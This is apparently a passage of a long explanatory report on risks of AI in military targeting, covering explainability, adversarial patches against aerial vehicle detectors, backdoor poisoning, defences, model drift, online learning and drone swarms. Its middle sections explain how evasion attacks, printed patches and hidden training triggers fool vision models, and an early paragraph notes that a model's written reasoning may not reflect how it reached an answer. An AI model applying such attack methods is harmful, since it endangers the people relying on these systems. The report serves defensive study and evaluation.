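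Training might reverse part of this trend. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) considers it promising to train models so that the information behind an answer passes through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the question to the answer. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. For now, a staff officer who asks a language model to assess a target should treat its written reasoning as a statement to check against other sources, not as a record of how the model reached its assessment.

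### Should armies use only systems they can explain?

Wood reports that numerous bodies want to keep unexplainable AI out of weapons, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense name explainability as a relevant factor. The argument for making explainability a condition of lawful use is roughly that commanders must judge in advance what an attack will hit, and cannot do so responsibly if nobody knows what the weapon responds to. Investigators will also need to find out why a strike went wrong. Kapusta and colleagues make the weaker claim that commanders may be unable or unwilling to trust recommendations that nobody can explain, and that explanations are one way to control some risks.

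Wood objects that the demand is irrelevant to many weapons in service because they contain little or no AI. A missile that homes in on radar emissions follows a simple criterion, and its users need to know when it works and when it doesn't, but not how to repair it. This argument holds for those missiles but doesn't cover systems such as Maven, which contain learned models.

His next objection is about time. If a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody reads its explanations during the mission. A list of explanations drawn up beforehand would be too long to use or would leave out something that mattered. When a person does supervise, a short explanation omits subtle factors, while a full one may take longer to read than there is time for in combat. Supporters of explainability can reply that explanations are most valuable before fielding, when developers can still discover that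 a model relies on sand. Wood agrees, and thinks designers and troubleshooters should have as much explainability as possible. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about explanations for soldiers in the field.

Wood fears that explainability could become a formality. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read a system's explanations can operate it, and provide too little training on it. The experiments on overreliance partly support this concern. He also points to the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In his account, the disaster would have happened even if the ship's combat system had been explainable, because the failures lay in how the crew worked with the system and how units communicated.

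Wood wants soldiers to work with AI systems much as handlers work with combat dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but trains with it for a long time and learns when it is likely to misbehave. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, he argues that people could reasonably trust an opaque system that had worked as intended under a great many test conditions, since they trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. He also argues that a system without explanations may even earn more trust than one whose explanations turn out to be wrong, because the lack of explanations makes it clear that people have to judge for themselves.

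One reply is that a good record covers only the conditions in which people have observed the system. OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the model's release to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Models also differ from dogs in ways that matter for safety. A dog gives its handler signs, such as faster sniffing, before it does something unwanted, while a learned model may give a wrong answer with the same high score as a right one. A dog's habits change slowly, but if developers retrain a model every few weeks, its handler may have to relearn its behavior each time. Every copy of a model also has the same fault, so a hundred handlers could run into it on the same day, whereas a dog's bad habit is limited to that dog.

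Wood could answer that explanations would not give soldiers those warning signs either, and that experienced handlers at least learn where a system predictably fails. He also accepts that some technical knowledge makes a handler better. These points are compatible with a narrower requirement than explainability in the field. Before fielding a system, developers would have to show which cues it relies on and test any explanations on the people who will use them, including in cases where the system is wrong. This would have a good chance of exposing a tank detector that relies on sand. It would probably not have caught the error in Kwik's drone, because nobody had an image of the cloth from the angle that caused it.

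## What changes when an enemy chooses the inputs?

The drone in Kwik's hypothetical case fails only when its camera sees a certain cloth from a certain angle. If people walk past at random, this rarely happens, and a low error rate describes the risk fairly well. But if an enemy knows about the fault and can show the camera the cloth at that angle, the error rate is of little use to a commander.

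### From average error to worst-case error

Engineers usually judge a model by its expected loss. This is the average penalty that a loss function $L$ gives the model's answers over the distribution $P$ of images and right labels:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this is simply the error rate. An enemy who can alter the images will try to make the penalty as large as possible. If $\Delta$ is the set of changes the enemy can make, such as every pattern that fits on the roof of a car, the worst-case loss is

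$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

An image now counts as an error if even one change from the set $\Delta$ would make the model get it wrong, so the worst-case loss can be close to 1 while the expected loss is close to 0. The worst-case loss also depends on which changes $\Delta$ contains, so calling a model "robust" means little without specifying them.

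The formula assumes that the enemy sees each image and then picks the most harmful change for it. An enemy who prints a pattern has to choose it in advance, and it has to work from many views. Suppose half of a camera's images show a vehicle from the front and half show it from the side. One pattern fools the model only from the front, and another only from the side. An enemy who can edit every image succeeds every time, but one who has to print a single pattern succeeds half the time.

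Now suppose that a vehicle can have 100 appearances, with different paint, nets and loads, and that a model has a 1% chance of misreading each. If these chances are independent, the probability that it misreads at least one is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Testers would rate this model 99% accurate, but there is a 63% chance that at least one appearance would hide the vehicle from it. An enemy who found that appearance could use it on every vehicle of that type.

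The 63% figure rests on the strong assumption that errors are independent. A model that copes with a green net will probably cope with a slightly darker one. If the model always misread either all 100 appearances or none, the chance of a weak spot would be only 1%. If it were certain to misread exactly one of the 100, the chance would be 100%. The average error is 1% in both cases, so it does not determine the worst case on its own.

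The other strong assumption is that the enemy can find the weak spot. An enemy who picks an appearance blindly has only a 1% chance of success. Testing ten appearances on a copy of the model would raise the chance of finding one that works to about 10%.

### How an evasion attack works

An evasion attack is an input that an adversary designs to make a fielded model get it wrong. The attacker's program works much like a training program, except that it adjusts the image to increase the model's loss instead of adjusting the model's weights to reduce it.

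Small changes chosen by an attacker do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose the raw value for "truck" is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixels, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker can change each pixel's brightness by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel in the harmful direction lowers the raw value by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift it by only about 0.006. If "truck" started at 3 and "bus" at 1, the attack would leave them level. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave a bit like a weighted sum when the changes are small.

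DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes a model that read a visually altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, described a sticker that could make a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

Many published attacks are purely digital, meaning that researchers edit the image after the camera has taken it. To do this in war, an enemy would need access to the drone's computer or data link, and anyone with that access could cause harm in simpler ways. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, notes that ordinary software and network vulnerabilities often matter more than new attacks on AI.

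An attacker can use a printed pattern without breaking into the system, but the pattern must still work once it has been printed and captured by a camera. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) notes that a printer can produce only some colours, that the decal has to fit on one flat panel, and that a camera high above blurs fine detail. In the paper's set-up, each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across.

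### Printed patches on real vehicles

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches with full knowledge of the detector they were attacking, an older model called YOLOv3, then printed them and photographed them from about 40 and 60 metres. In digital tests, strips on the ground around the car worked best, cutting the detector's "objectness" score, its confidence that an object is present, by 85.5% on average. In the printed tests, a patch on the roof was more reliable than the strips and lowered the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being consistently visible.

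Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, fixed printed patches to the roofs of cars under a stationary camera that looked down on a side street. An undefended detector's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01. A version with extra training on 780 images of the same street averaged 0.38, though this varied a lot from image to image. Detectors usually ignore anything below 0.50, so the undefended one would have missed nearly every patched car. We can't tell from the second detector's average confidence what share of cars it missed.

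A patch may also work by covering part of the car, but in one test its pattern mattered far more. When Wang and colleagues digitally added a patch of random colours to cars in drone footage, the undefended detector's confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.66. With an optimised patch, it fell to 0.04.

Shrestha and colleagues found nearly the opposite for their detectors. They compared each patch with a control patch of the same size and concluded that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. In simulation, the patch's own pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points for any of the four detectors, but 12 points for one of the models that label an image pixel by pixel. The team detected no effect from printed decals, but the experiment was small enough that the true rate could have been as high as 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the printed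 decals might have worked as well as the simulated ones.

The difference in results may be due to distance and to how much the attackers knew. Wang and colleagues made their patch for the undefended detector it fooled, whereas the patch in Shrestha and colleagues' study had not been optimised against most of the models tested. Earlier studies that Shrestha and colleagues cite also have conflicting results. Du and colleagues found that printed patches on and near cars fooled an overhead detector, while Hartnett and colleagues found such attacks much harder than earlier work had suggested.

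How well an adversarial patch works also depends on camera angle and light. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 phone-camera frames of a printed patch. The defended detectors' average precision was 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. The attack weakened as the light got brighter. An attacker on a battlefield would have little control over the angle or the light.

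### Decoys, camouflage and Ukraine

Armies have long used dummy tanks and camouflage nets to deceive human observers. An enemy can use them against an AI model without knowing anything about it, and they can also fool the people who check the model's output.

Suppose an enemy has 10 real tanks and puts out 40 inflatable ones, and a detector flags 95% of the real tanks and 90% of the decoys. It raises 45.5 alarms on average, of which 9.5 are for real tanks, so only about 21% of the alarms are right. In one sense the detector is working well, because the decoys do look like tanks. If a decoy and a tank produce the same image, training on more such images won't help the detector tell them apart. Another sensor, such as one that measures heat, might distinguish them, but the enemy could then put heaters in the decoys.

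At Saber Junction, a US Army exercise in 2026, the opposing force set out inflatable vehicles to distract the 173rd Airborne Brigade's reconnaissance drones. DroneXL (2026) describes this as a tactic borrowed from the war in Ukraine. The common use of decoys there is good evidence that armies find them worthwhile, but weak evidence about AI, because most decoys would be just as useful against a person watching a screen.

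A better example is Russia's practice of laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. A person would still recognise it, so the tyres seem meant to fool software. It is unclear how many aircraft they have saved, if any. Maven's failures in Ukraine, which Manson described, came from snow and wrecked tanks and can be explained without deception.

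Nothing comparable is public about optimised patches. DARPA's web page for *SABER*, a programme that tests military AI against attack, acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in practice in operational settings. A tank crew has good reason to prefer a net or a decoy, because a failed patch gives no protection and its bright pattern may make the tank easier for people to see.

### Poisoned training data

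Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A crude attacker might label many tanks as trucks. This would make the model worse overall, so ordinary tests would have a good chance of revealing the problem.

A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker plants images in the training set so that the model learns to respond to a particular mark, called a trigger. The labels can all be correct. The model works normally until the trigger appears in an input, so a test cannot reveal the backdoor if none of the test images contains the trigger.

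The National Academies consider it intractable to test every possible trigger, and theorists have shown that some backdoors can be undetectable in principle. The National Academies therefore recommend making tampering difficult and running monitors to detect drops in a system's performance. Testers can plant a backdoor and check whether the monitor detects it. But a monitor that looks for a general drop may miss a trigger that appears on only one vehicle.

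An attacker might tamper with a public image collection or with a free model that a contractor later builds on. An enemy could also influence training without touching a computer, and the National Academies want the Air Force to study how camouflage could do this. The Americans retrained their algorithms on satellite images of the Russian tanks outside Kyiv. An enemy who expected such retraining could park its tanks in view with a conspicuous marking, then remove the marking before an attack. The model might have learned to rely on the marking and fail to recognize the tanks without it. If a model kept learning in the field, the enemy would have more chances to influence its training.

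Poisoning is a plausible risk with little public evidence to support it. DARPA says research has confirmed the theoretical risk, but groups poisoning with attacks that nobody has practically demonstrated in operational settings.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train a model on attacks. For each batch of images, a program searches for the changes that raise the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. In symbols, the training program looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

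$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The program can only approximate the maximum, so the formula is not a guarantee. A change that the program missed may still fool the model, and so may a change outside $\Delta$. If training covered only faint noise over the whole image, there is no reason to expect protection against a bright patch on the roof.

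Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20%, and a 36% fall in average precision for one object detector. Adversarial training also requires a lot of data and computing power. When they tried it with fewer than 1,000 images, which is what a new site might provide, training was unstable and the results were consistently bad. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the trade-off between robustness and performance was not understood even on standard test collections.

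Wang and colleagues' own defence, ARMOR, is a less demanding substitute. During training, they black out the background around each car and put a patch of random colours on the car, so the detector learns to find cars from what is still visible. The table shows each model's average confidence on cars. The informed attacker optimised the patch against the model in each row, while the uninformed attacker used a patch made for the undefended detector. The printed patches were also made for the undefended detector.

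| Detector | No patch | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Extra training on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

These are among the most recent published results for defences against patches on vehicles seen from above. None of the rival defences averaged more than 0.48 against the uninformed attacker or 0.30 against the informed one. ARMOR is clearly better, but Wang and colleagues also tried five variations of the informed attack, and the strongest reduced its confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. On motion-blurred images with no patch, ARMOR's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector.

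The test used 63 images from one street, so the ranking could easily change elsewhere. The National Academies criticize standard test collections more broadly as inadequate for simulating attacks in operations.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. One method is randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and takes the most common label. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

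$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius $r$ is about 0.32.

That covers faint noise but not a sticker. A patch that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each has a total change of about 15.8, roughly 50 times the limit. Wang and colleagues also call the method impractical for detection because it must run the model thousands of times for each video frame. In their tests, it did badly even against patches of random colours.

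Other certificates are designed for patches. Suppose a system labels a photograph 100 times, each time from a different narrow strip, and takes a vote. If a patch of a given size can touch at most 12 strips, it can change at most 12 votes. A result of 70 votes for truck and 30 for bus is safe, because the patch can at most narrow it to 58 to 42. But the patch could reverse a result of 60 to 40 by making it 48 to 52.

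This defence makes the model slower and less accurate because it has to recognise things from narrow strips of the image. The National Academies quote work by Salman and colleagues in which a newer type of network greatly reduced both problems. But the proof still covers only patches up to a certain size in one place. It also guarantees only that the answer will not change, so if the system mistakes a bus for a tank to begin with, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer.

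*GRAPHITE* (2020) showed how much the stated limits of a proof matter. It tested PatchGuard, a provable defence against a single patch, with changes of arbitrary shape on a small set of digital images, and the defence was not effective. The attack did not refute the proof, because it broke the assumption on which the proof rests, but an enemy is free to do the same.

### Why published defences fail

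Researchers often test a new defence on attacks that existed before it. A fairer test lets attackers study the defence and then design an attack against it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences this way in 2018, all from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference, and defeated six completely and one partly. Many of those defences had only made it harder to calculate which changes to the input would raise the loss, so the attackers used an approximation. Wang and colleagues note that informed attacks have also broken defences that compress an image or rebuild it from small pieces.

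Some defences do worse in other tests than in their own, even when the attack is not tailored to them. *PAD* (2024) describes a method that looks for patches and removes them before the image reaches the detector. In its own test on photographs of printed patches, PAD cut the attack's success rate to 2.27%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, it did well on digital images, but many other defences surpassed it on printed patches because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it left the detector's confidence on patched cars below 0.50. These results do not contradict each other, because PAD's own test used patches meant to make a detector report a particular false object, while Wang and colleagues used patches meant to hide a real one. But a buyer who had seen only the 2.27% figure would have expected much more protection.

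In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to deal with this pattern. DARPA's *GARD* explained that existing defences worked only against particular attacks. GARD's researchers released the Armory testbed, the collection of photographs of printed patches that PAD used, and sample defences for researchers to study. They also extended an existing library of attacks and defences. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can alter Armory's scenarios to check whether a defence still works when conditions change.

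DefenseScoop reported in March 2024 that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek called the defences state of the art but gave no figures for how well they work. GARD's testing tools are probably its more lasting result, since they make it easier to catch a weak defence before anyone relies on it.

### How much does the attacker have to know?

Kwik argues that attackers have a basic advantage because they need only one edge case that works, while defenders can only prevent attacks on weaknesses they already know about. He infers that an army that is unaware of a fault its enemy exploits has not necessarily been negligent. He also says, citing earlier work, that complete security is impossible. That is right for changes to inputs that nobody has specified in advance, though a certificate can provide security against a narrow set of specified changes.

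An attacker has to find the edge case, which is difficult. The National Academies found that existing research assumes the attacker has unimpeded access to the model, which is unlikely if the Air Force protects its systems normally. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) likewise says that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

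An attacker without access to the defender's model can build a patch for a similar public model and hope that it transfers. In ARMOR's tests, a patch made for the undefended YOLOv3 cut the confidence of a retrained copy from 0.96 to 0.36. On YOLOv11n, a much smaller and newer design that had also trained on local images, the same patch cut confidence only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the usual threshold. An army that builds on a popular free model therefore makes this attack easier than one that uses an unusual design. The attackers in these tests had the same training images as the defender, which a real enemy might not.

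Attackers lack feedback as well. In a laboratory, the program designing a patch gets a new score after every change. But if a patched tank survives a day at the front, its crew cannot easily tell whether the patch worked, the drone's operator was looking elsewhere, or no drone came.

If the enemy captures a drone and can extract its model, they can test adversarial patches on it as often as they like, and any that work will also work on every other drone with the same weights. The defender could encrypt the weights, replace the model after losing a drone, or fly several different models at once. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably models that an army keeps secret until a war starts.

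The advantage therefore depends on access. Kwik's asymmetry holds up better as a claim about uncertainty than as a prediction of who will win, for which it is too simple. A commander can estimate how often snow will fall, but cannot easily tell whether the enemy has captured a drone, copied its model and found a pattern that works. Even a perfect record so far might only mean that the enemy is saving the pattern for an important day.

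DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme, unrelated to the Army exercise, is meant to replace some of this guesswork with measurements. Its red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks autonomous vehicles in realistic exercises. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, followed by a similar stage with drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will get different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much access matters. One of the ground vehicles has both cameras and a laser scanner, so the red team may need more than a pattern that fools only the cameras.

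Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, or the links that carry data between them. Jamming the link to a drone's operator, for instance, stops the operator from correcting the model's errors, even though it does not cause them. DARPA calls the operational risks of such attacks "largely unknown". SABER was due to last 24 months from 2025, and no results from its exercises appear to be public.

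## What happens when conditions or the system itself change after fielding?

A model can become less useful without anyone attacking it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a team of Ukrainian volunteers trained models to track Russian vehicles, using footage from fixed cameras along major roads. When the Russians retreated from the north, most of that traffic stopped. The models then became less useful, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews. The team switched to drone footage, in which the angle, resolution and size of the vehicles vary much more.

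### How a model goes out of date

Some changes are easy to foresee. Snow returns every winter, so last winter's images become useful again, and CSIS notes that the Ukrainian team's labelling rules account for the season. Damage to the terrain mostly lasts until the war ends. Shelling strips tree lines bare and wrecks pile up beside roads, so a model that relies on trees to find hidden tanks gradually loses that cue.

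Tactics can change within weeks. In late 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began advancing in thick fog, because most Ukrainian drones carried daylight cameras that could not see through it. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras to a large share of its drones. Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four at the end of the year. The cameras probably contributed, though Russia also had 35,000 troops killed or wounded that month.

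An army can cause distribution shift by improving its own equipment. If it switches to thermal cameras, a recognition model trained on daylight images would need training on thermal ones, because a thermal image shows a warm engine instead of green paint. Retraining on more daylight images would not solve this problem.

Equipment can also change in appearance. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (June 2026) described Russian military vehicles with vivid zebra stripes. According to UNITED24 Media, Russian military Telegram channels explained the stripes as a way to confuse AI-assisted drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, but engineers would have to retrain a model on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern. RFE/RL had already seen a truck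 with black-and-white swirls.

Engineers could instead make the model less sensitive to paint, but RFE/RL quotes a warning that a model trained on military buses should not start to detect school buses as well. It is hard to tell how well the stripes work, because there seem to be no public figures comparing hit rates for striped and plain trucks.

### The update cycle

Suppose an enemy changes the look of its vehicles every 30 days. The defending force needs 21 days to collect images of the new look, retrain its model, test it and release it. The force then has an outdated model for the first 21 days of every 30, or 70% of the time. If an update takes $L$ days and the enemy changes every $T$ days, the share of time with an outdated model is

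$$\min\left(1,\frac{L}{T}\right)$$

Suppose an enemy changes the look of its vehicles every 30 days, and a model detects 90% of vehicles with the look it was trained on and 40% of the others. If an update takes 21 days, the model is outdated for 21 of every 30 days and detects 55% of vehicles on average. If an update takes longer than 30 days, the enemy has changed again before the new model arrives, so the model is always outdated, though it may still be of some use.

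| Time needed for an update | Enemy changes every 14 days | Enemy changes every 30 days | Enemy changes every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 23% | 8% |
| 21 days | 100% | 70% | 23% |
| 60 days | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The calculation assumes that the force notices each change at once. If it takes five days to notice, the 70% rises to 87%. The calculation also assumes that the enemy changes on a fixed schedule. If the changes come at random, once every 30 days on average, the share with a 21-day update is

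$$1-e^{-21/30}\approx 0.50$$

The force does better in this case because some gaps between changes are long. For the same reason, even a force that needs 60 days to update its model would have a current one about 14% of the time.

The 14 and 90 days in the table roughly match Samuel Bendett's estimate for Ukraine in 2025. Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, estimated that both sides develop new drones and new defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study with 38 interviewees, also measures the cycles in weeks. These estimates cover radios, airframes and jammers as well as learned models. For instance, Molloy reports that small attack drones mainly used two radio bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz, but later used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. This change meant that jamming them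 took far more equipment, but it did not require retraining a recognition model.

Zvook is a network of microphones that uses a trained model to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then trains the model and upgrades all the sensors remotely. The delay matters because many Ukrainian radars stay off, to avoid attracting attacks, until the microphones raise an alarm. Zvook might still recognise an unfamiliar drone as some kind of aircraft, since it separates aerial threats from other sounds before it identifies the type.

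Western forces would currently find it hard to keep up. CEPA puts the US Army's development cycle for whole weapons at three or four years. An army can update a model much faster than it can buy a drone, but only if its contracts and approval procedures allow it.

### How a model learns in the field

Online learning could shorten the delay, because the model keeps updating from new data after an army has fielded it. Suppose a drone labels a vehicle as a truck and its operator corrects the label to "tank". The drone's software then adjusts its weights slightly, as a training program does, and uses the new weights for the next image. In symbols,

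$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t),y_t\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of weights before the correction, $x_t$ is the image and $y_t$ is the right label. The loss $L$ is the penalty for the wrong answer, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how strongly the loss depends on each weight. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size.

If a model could learn a new paint scheme from a day of corrections, it would be outdated only 3% of the time against an enemy that repaints every 30 days. Kwik therefore thinks online learning may be invaluable for many military uses. He compares it to spam filters, which keep adapting as spammers change their methods.

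Users of a spam filter label huge numbers of messages for it by marking them as junk, but a drone may never receive confirmation of whether the vehicle it hit was a tank. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, expect that few if any of the examples a machine meets in battle will have useful labels. They also point out that deep learning normally lets each example change the model only a little, whereas a machine in combat would have to learn from a handful of examples. Without labels, the software could treat its own confident answers as correct, but it would then also train on its mistakes.

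When a model learns to handle new conditions, it can also lose its ability to handle old ones. For example, a toy model might have one weight, $w$, and one input, $b$, which is 1 if an object is brighter than the ground behind it and −1 if it is darker. The model reports a tank whenever $w\times b$ is above zero. In winter, tanks look dark against the snow, so the model detects them with a weight of −1. In spring, they look bright against wet black soil, and the model misses them all. If each correction raises the weight by 0.3, four corrections bring it to 0.2, and the model then detects tanks on black soil but misses every tank on snow.

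Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. A real network has millions of weights and could retain both skills, but each training step reduces the loss only on the current images, and nothing in the formula protects what the network learned earlier. The usual remedy is to mix old images in with the new ones, which takes memory and computing power that a cheap drone may not have.

Online learning also gives an enemy more chances to poison the training data. In the toy example, four false corrections would be enough to stop the model from detecting tanks on snow.

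An update can also make an earlier test result out of date, because that result describes the weights before the update. Some writers argue that a system that learns in use invalidates its approval as soon as it starts working. Kwik considers this worry valid but often overstated, since changing individual weights does not fundamentally alter how a model behaves. That is usually true of a single small step. But the toy model's first three corrections change none of its answers and the fourth changes all of them, which someone checking only the size of each step could not have predicted.

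Copies of a model that learn separately also diverge. As a hundred drones learn over different villages, testing one becomes a less and less reliable guide to how the others will behave. One benefit is that a fault one drone picks up does not automatically appear in the rest. But investigators of a strike that went wrong would need a record of that drone's weights at the time.

### Freezing a model or updating it in stages

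An army can freeze a model's weights at release, so that the model in use remains the one that was tested. Soldiers who learn where it fails can then expect it to keep failing there. Kwik accepts that freezing makes a system more predictable but says it also makes the system slower to adapt to new conditions and to an enemy who adapts. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in the Homeland Security Newswire commentary *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification may become less certain when an adaptive weapon meets conditions that its tests did not include. Such conditions may also make a frozen weapon's certification less certain, but testers at least know which model to retest.

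Staged updates are a middle course. The model stays frozen in the field while engineers retrain a copy on new images, and the copy replaces the fielded model only after passing tests. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* says that adapting machines during contact with the enemy is unrealistic with current technology and recommends doing so between engagements.

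CSIS reports that engineers in Ukraine frequently retrain target recognition models to deal with new decoys and camouflage. They prefer small models, which take less time to retrain and run on cheap chips. The defence ministry's team keeps a separate set of test images that show, for example, a particular tank in different colours, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. If the team also kept images from past seasons in that set, it could detect when a retrained model could no longer recognise a tank in snow.

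Testing takes time, however. Suppose the 21-day update consists of 10 days to collect and label images, two to retrain the model, seven to test it and two to release it. Cutting the tests to two days would reduce the share of time the model is outdated from 70% to 53%, and a force that is losing vehicles every day will be tempted to make that cut.

A software update that fixes one problem can create another. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How Software Modifications Affects Drone Warfare* describes a Russian group that modified the radio software of small attack drones, releasing new versions every month or even every two weeks. Ukrainian operators had been faking the control signal to stop the drones' motors in mid-air, so the group removed the ability to switch off the motors during flight. The drones' own operators then could not switch off the motors after arming a drone,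 and some people were hurt. This was hand-written code, where side effects should be easier to spot than in a retrained model.

Cutting collection and labelling from 10 days to five would save as much time as the shorter tests. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, an interviewee says that labelling and cleaning data, along with training the model, is always the slowest and most expensive part of the work. Ukraine has since opened a platform on which allies and companies can train models with its battlefield data. The defence minister, quoted in The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*, says the data include millions of annotated images.

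How an army releases an update also affects the risk. Upgrading every sensor at once, as Zvook does, closes a gap quickly but spreads any new fault just as fast. An army could send the update to a few units first and keep the old version ready in case it needs to revert.

### Does any weapon in service learn in use?

There seems to be no public report of a fielded weapon that retrains itself in combat. Two reports from 2026 could be mistaken for examples. In June a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that 10 drones had lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself.

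If the reports are accurate, both cases involved autonomous weapons. But a drone can select and attack targets with weights that never change, and neither report includes any sign that the weights changed. Areej, who discusses both cases, also says they do not show military AI adapting to battlefield data.

CSIS describes the AI on Ukrainian drones as limited to basic recognition and tracking. It also writes that machine learning allows drones to learn from each operation and refine their responses, but its concrete examples all involve engineers who retrain models and send out updates. An army with a weapon that learned in combat might keep it secret, so the lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that none exists.

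### What a swarm can do that one drone cannot

A system can also behave unexpectedly when none of its parts has changed. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with each other without a person steering each one. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, drones in a swarm rely on AI to work together and divide tasks, and they also need machine learning to recognise images and avoid collisions. Kwik warns that simple instructions for each unit can make the group behave unpredictably.

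Suppose each of 20 drones has a 1% chance of mistaking a certain civilian truck for a military one, and the errors are independent. A drone attacks if it classifies the truck as military or if another drone signals that it is attacking. The chance that at least one of the 20 makes the mistake is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

When one does, all 20 attack. Testers who flew a single drone would have measured a 1% risk, but the swarm's risk is 18%.

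If the drones attack only when at least three of them independently classify the truck as military, the risk falls to about 0.1%, even though only the rule about messages has changed. But if all 20 carry the same model and see the truck from the same side, they may all misclassify it together, and the risk is then 1% under either rule.

A physical experiment with human drivers shows a similar effect. In 2008 a team led by the Japanese physicist Yuki Sugiyama had 22 cars drive around a 230-metre circular track at about 30 kilometres an hour, with each driver simply following the car in front. A traffic jam eventually formed with no obstacle to cause it, and it moved backwards around the circle. Small reactions can add up to a jam. If each driver brakes 10% harder than the one ahead, a slowdown of 1 kilometre an hour grows to 6.7 over 20 cars. A test with two cars would show only the extra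 10%, which seems too small to matter.

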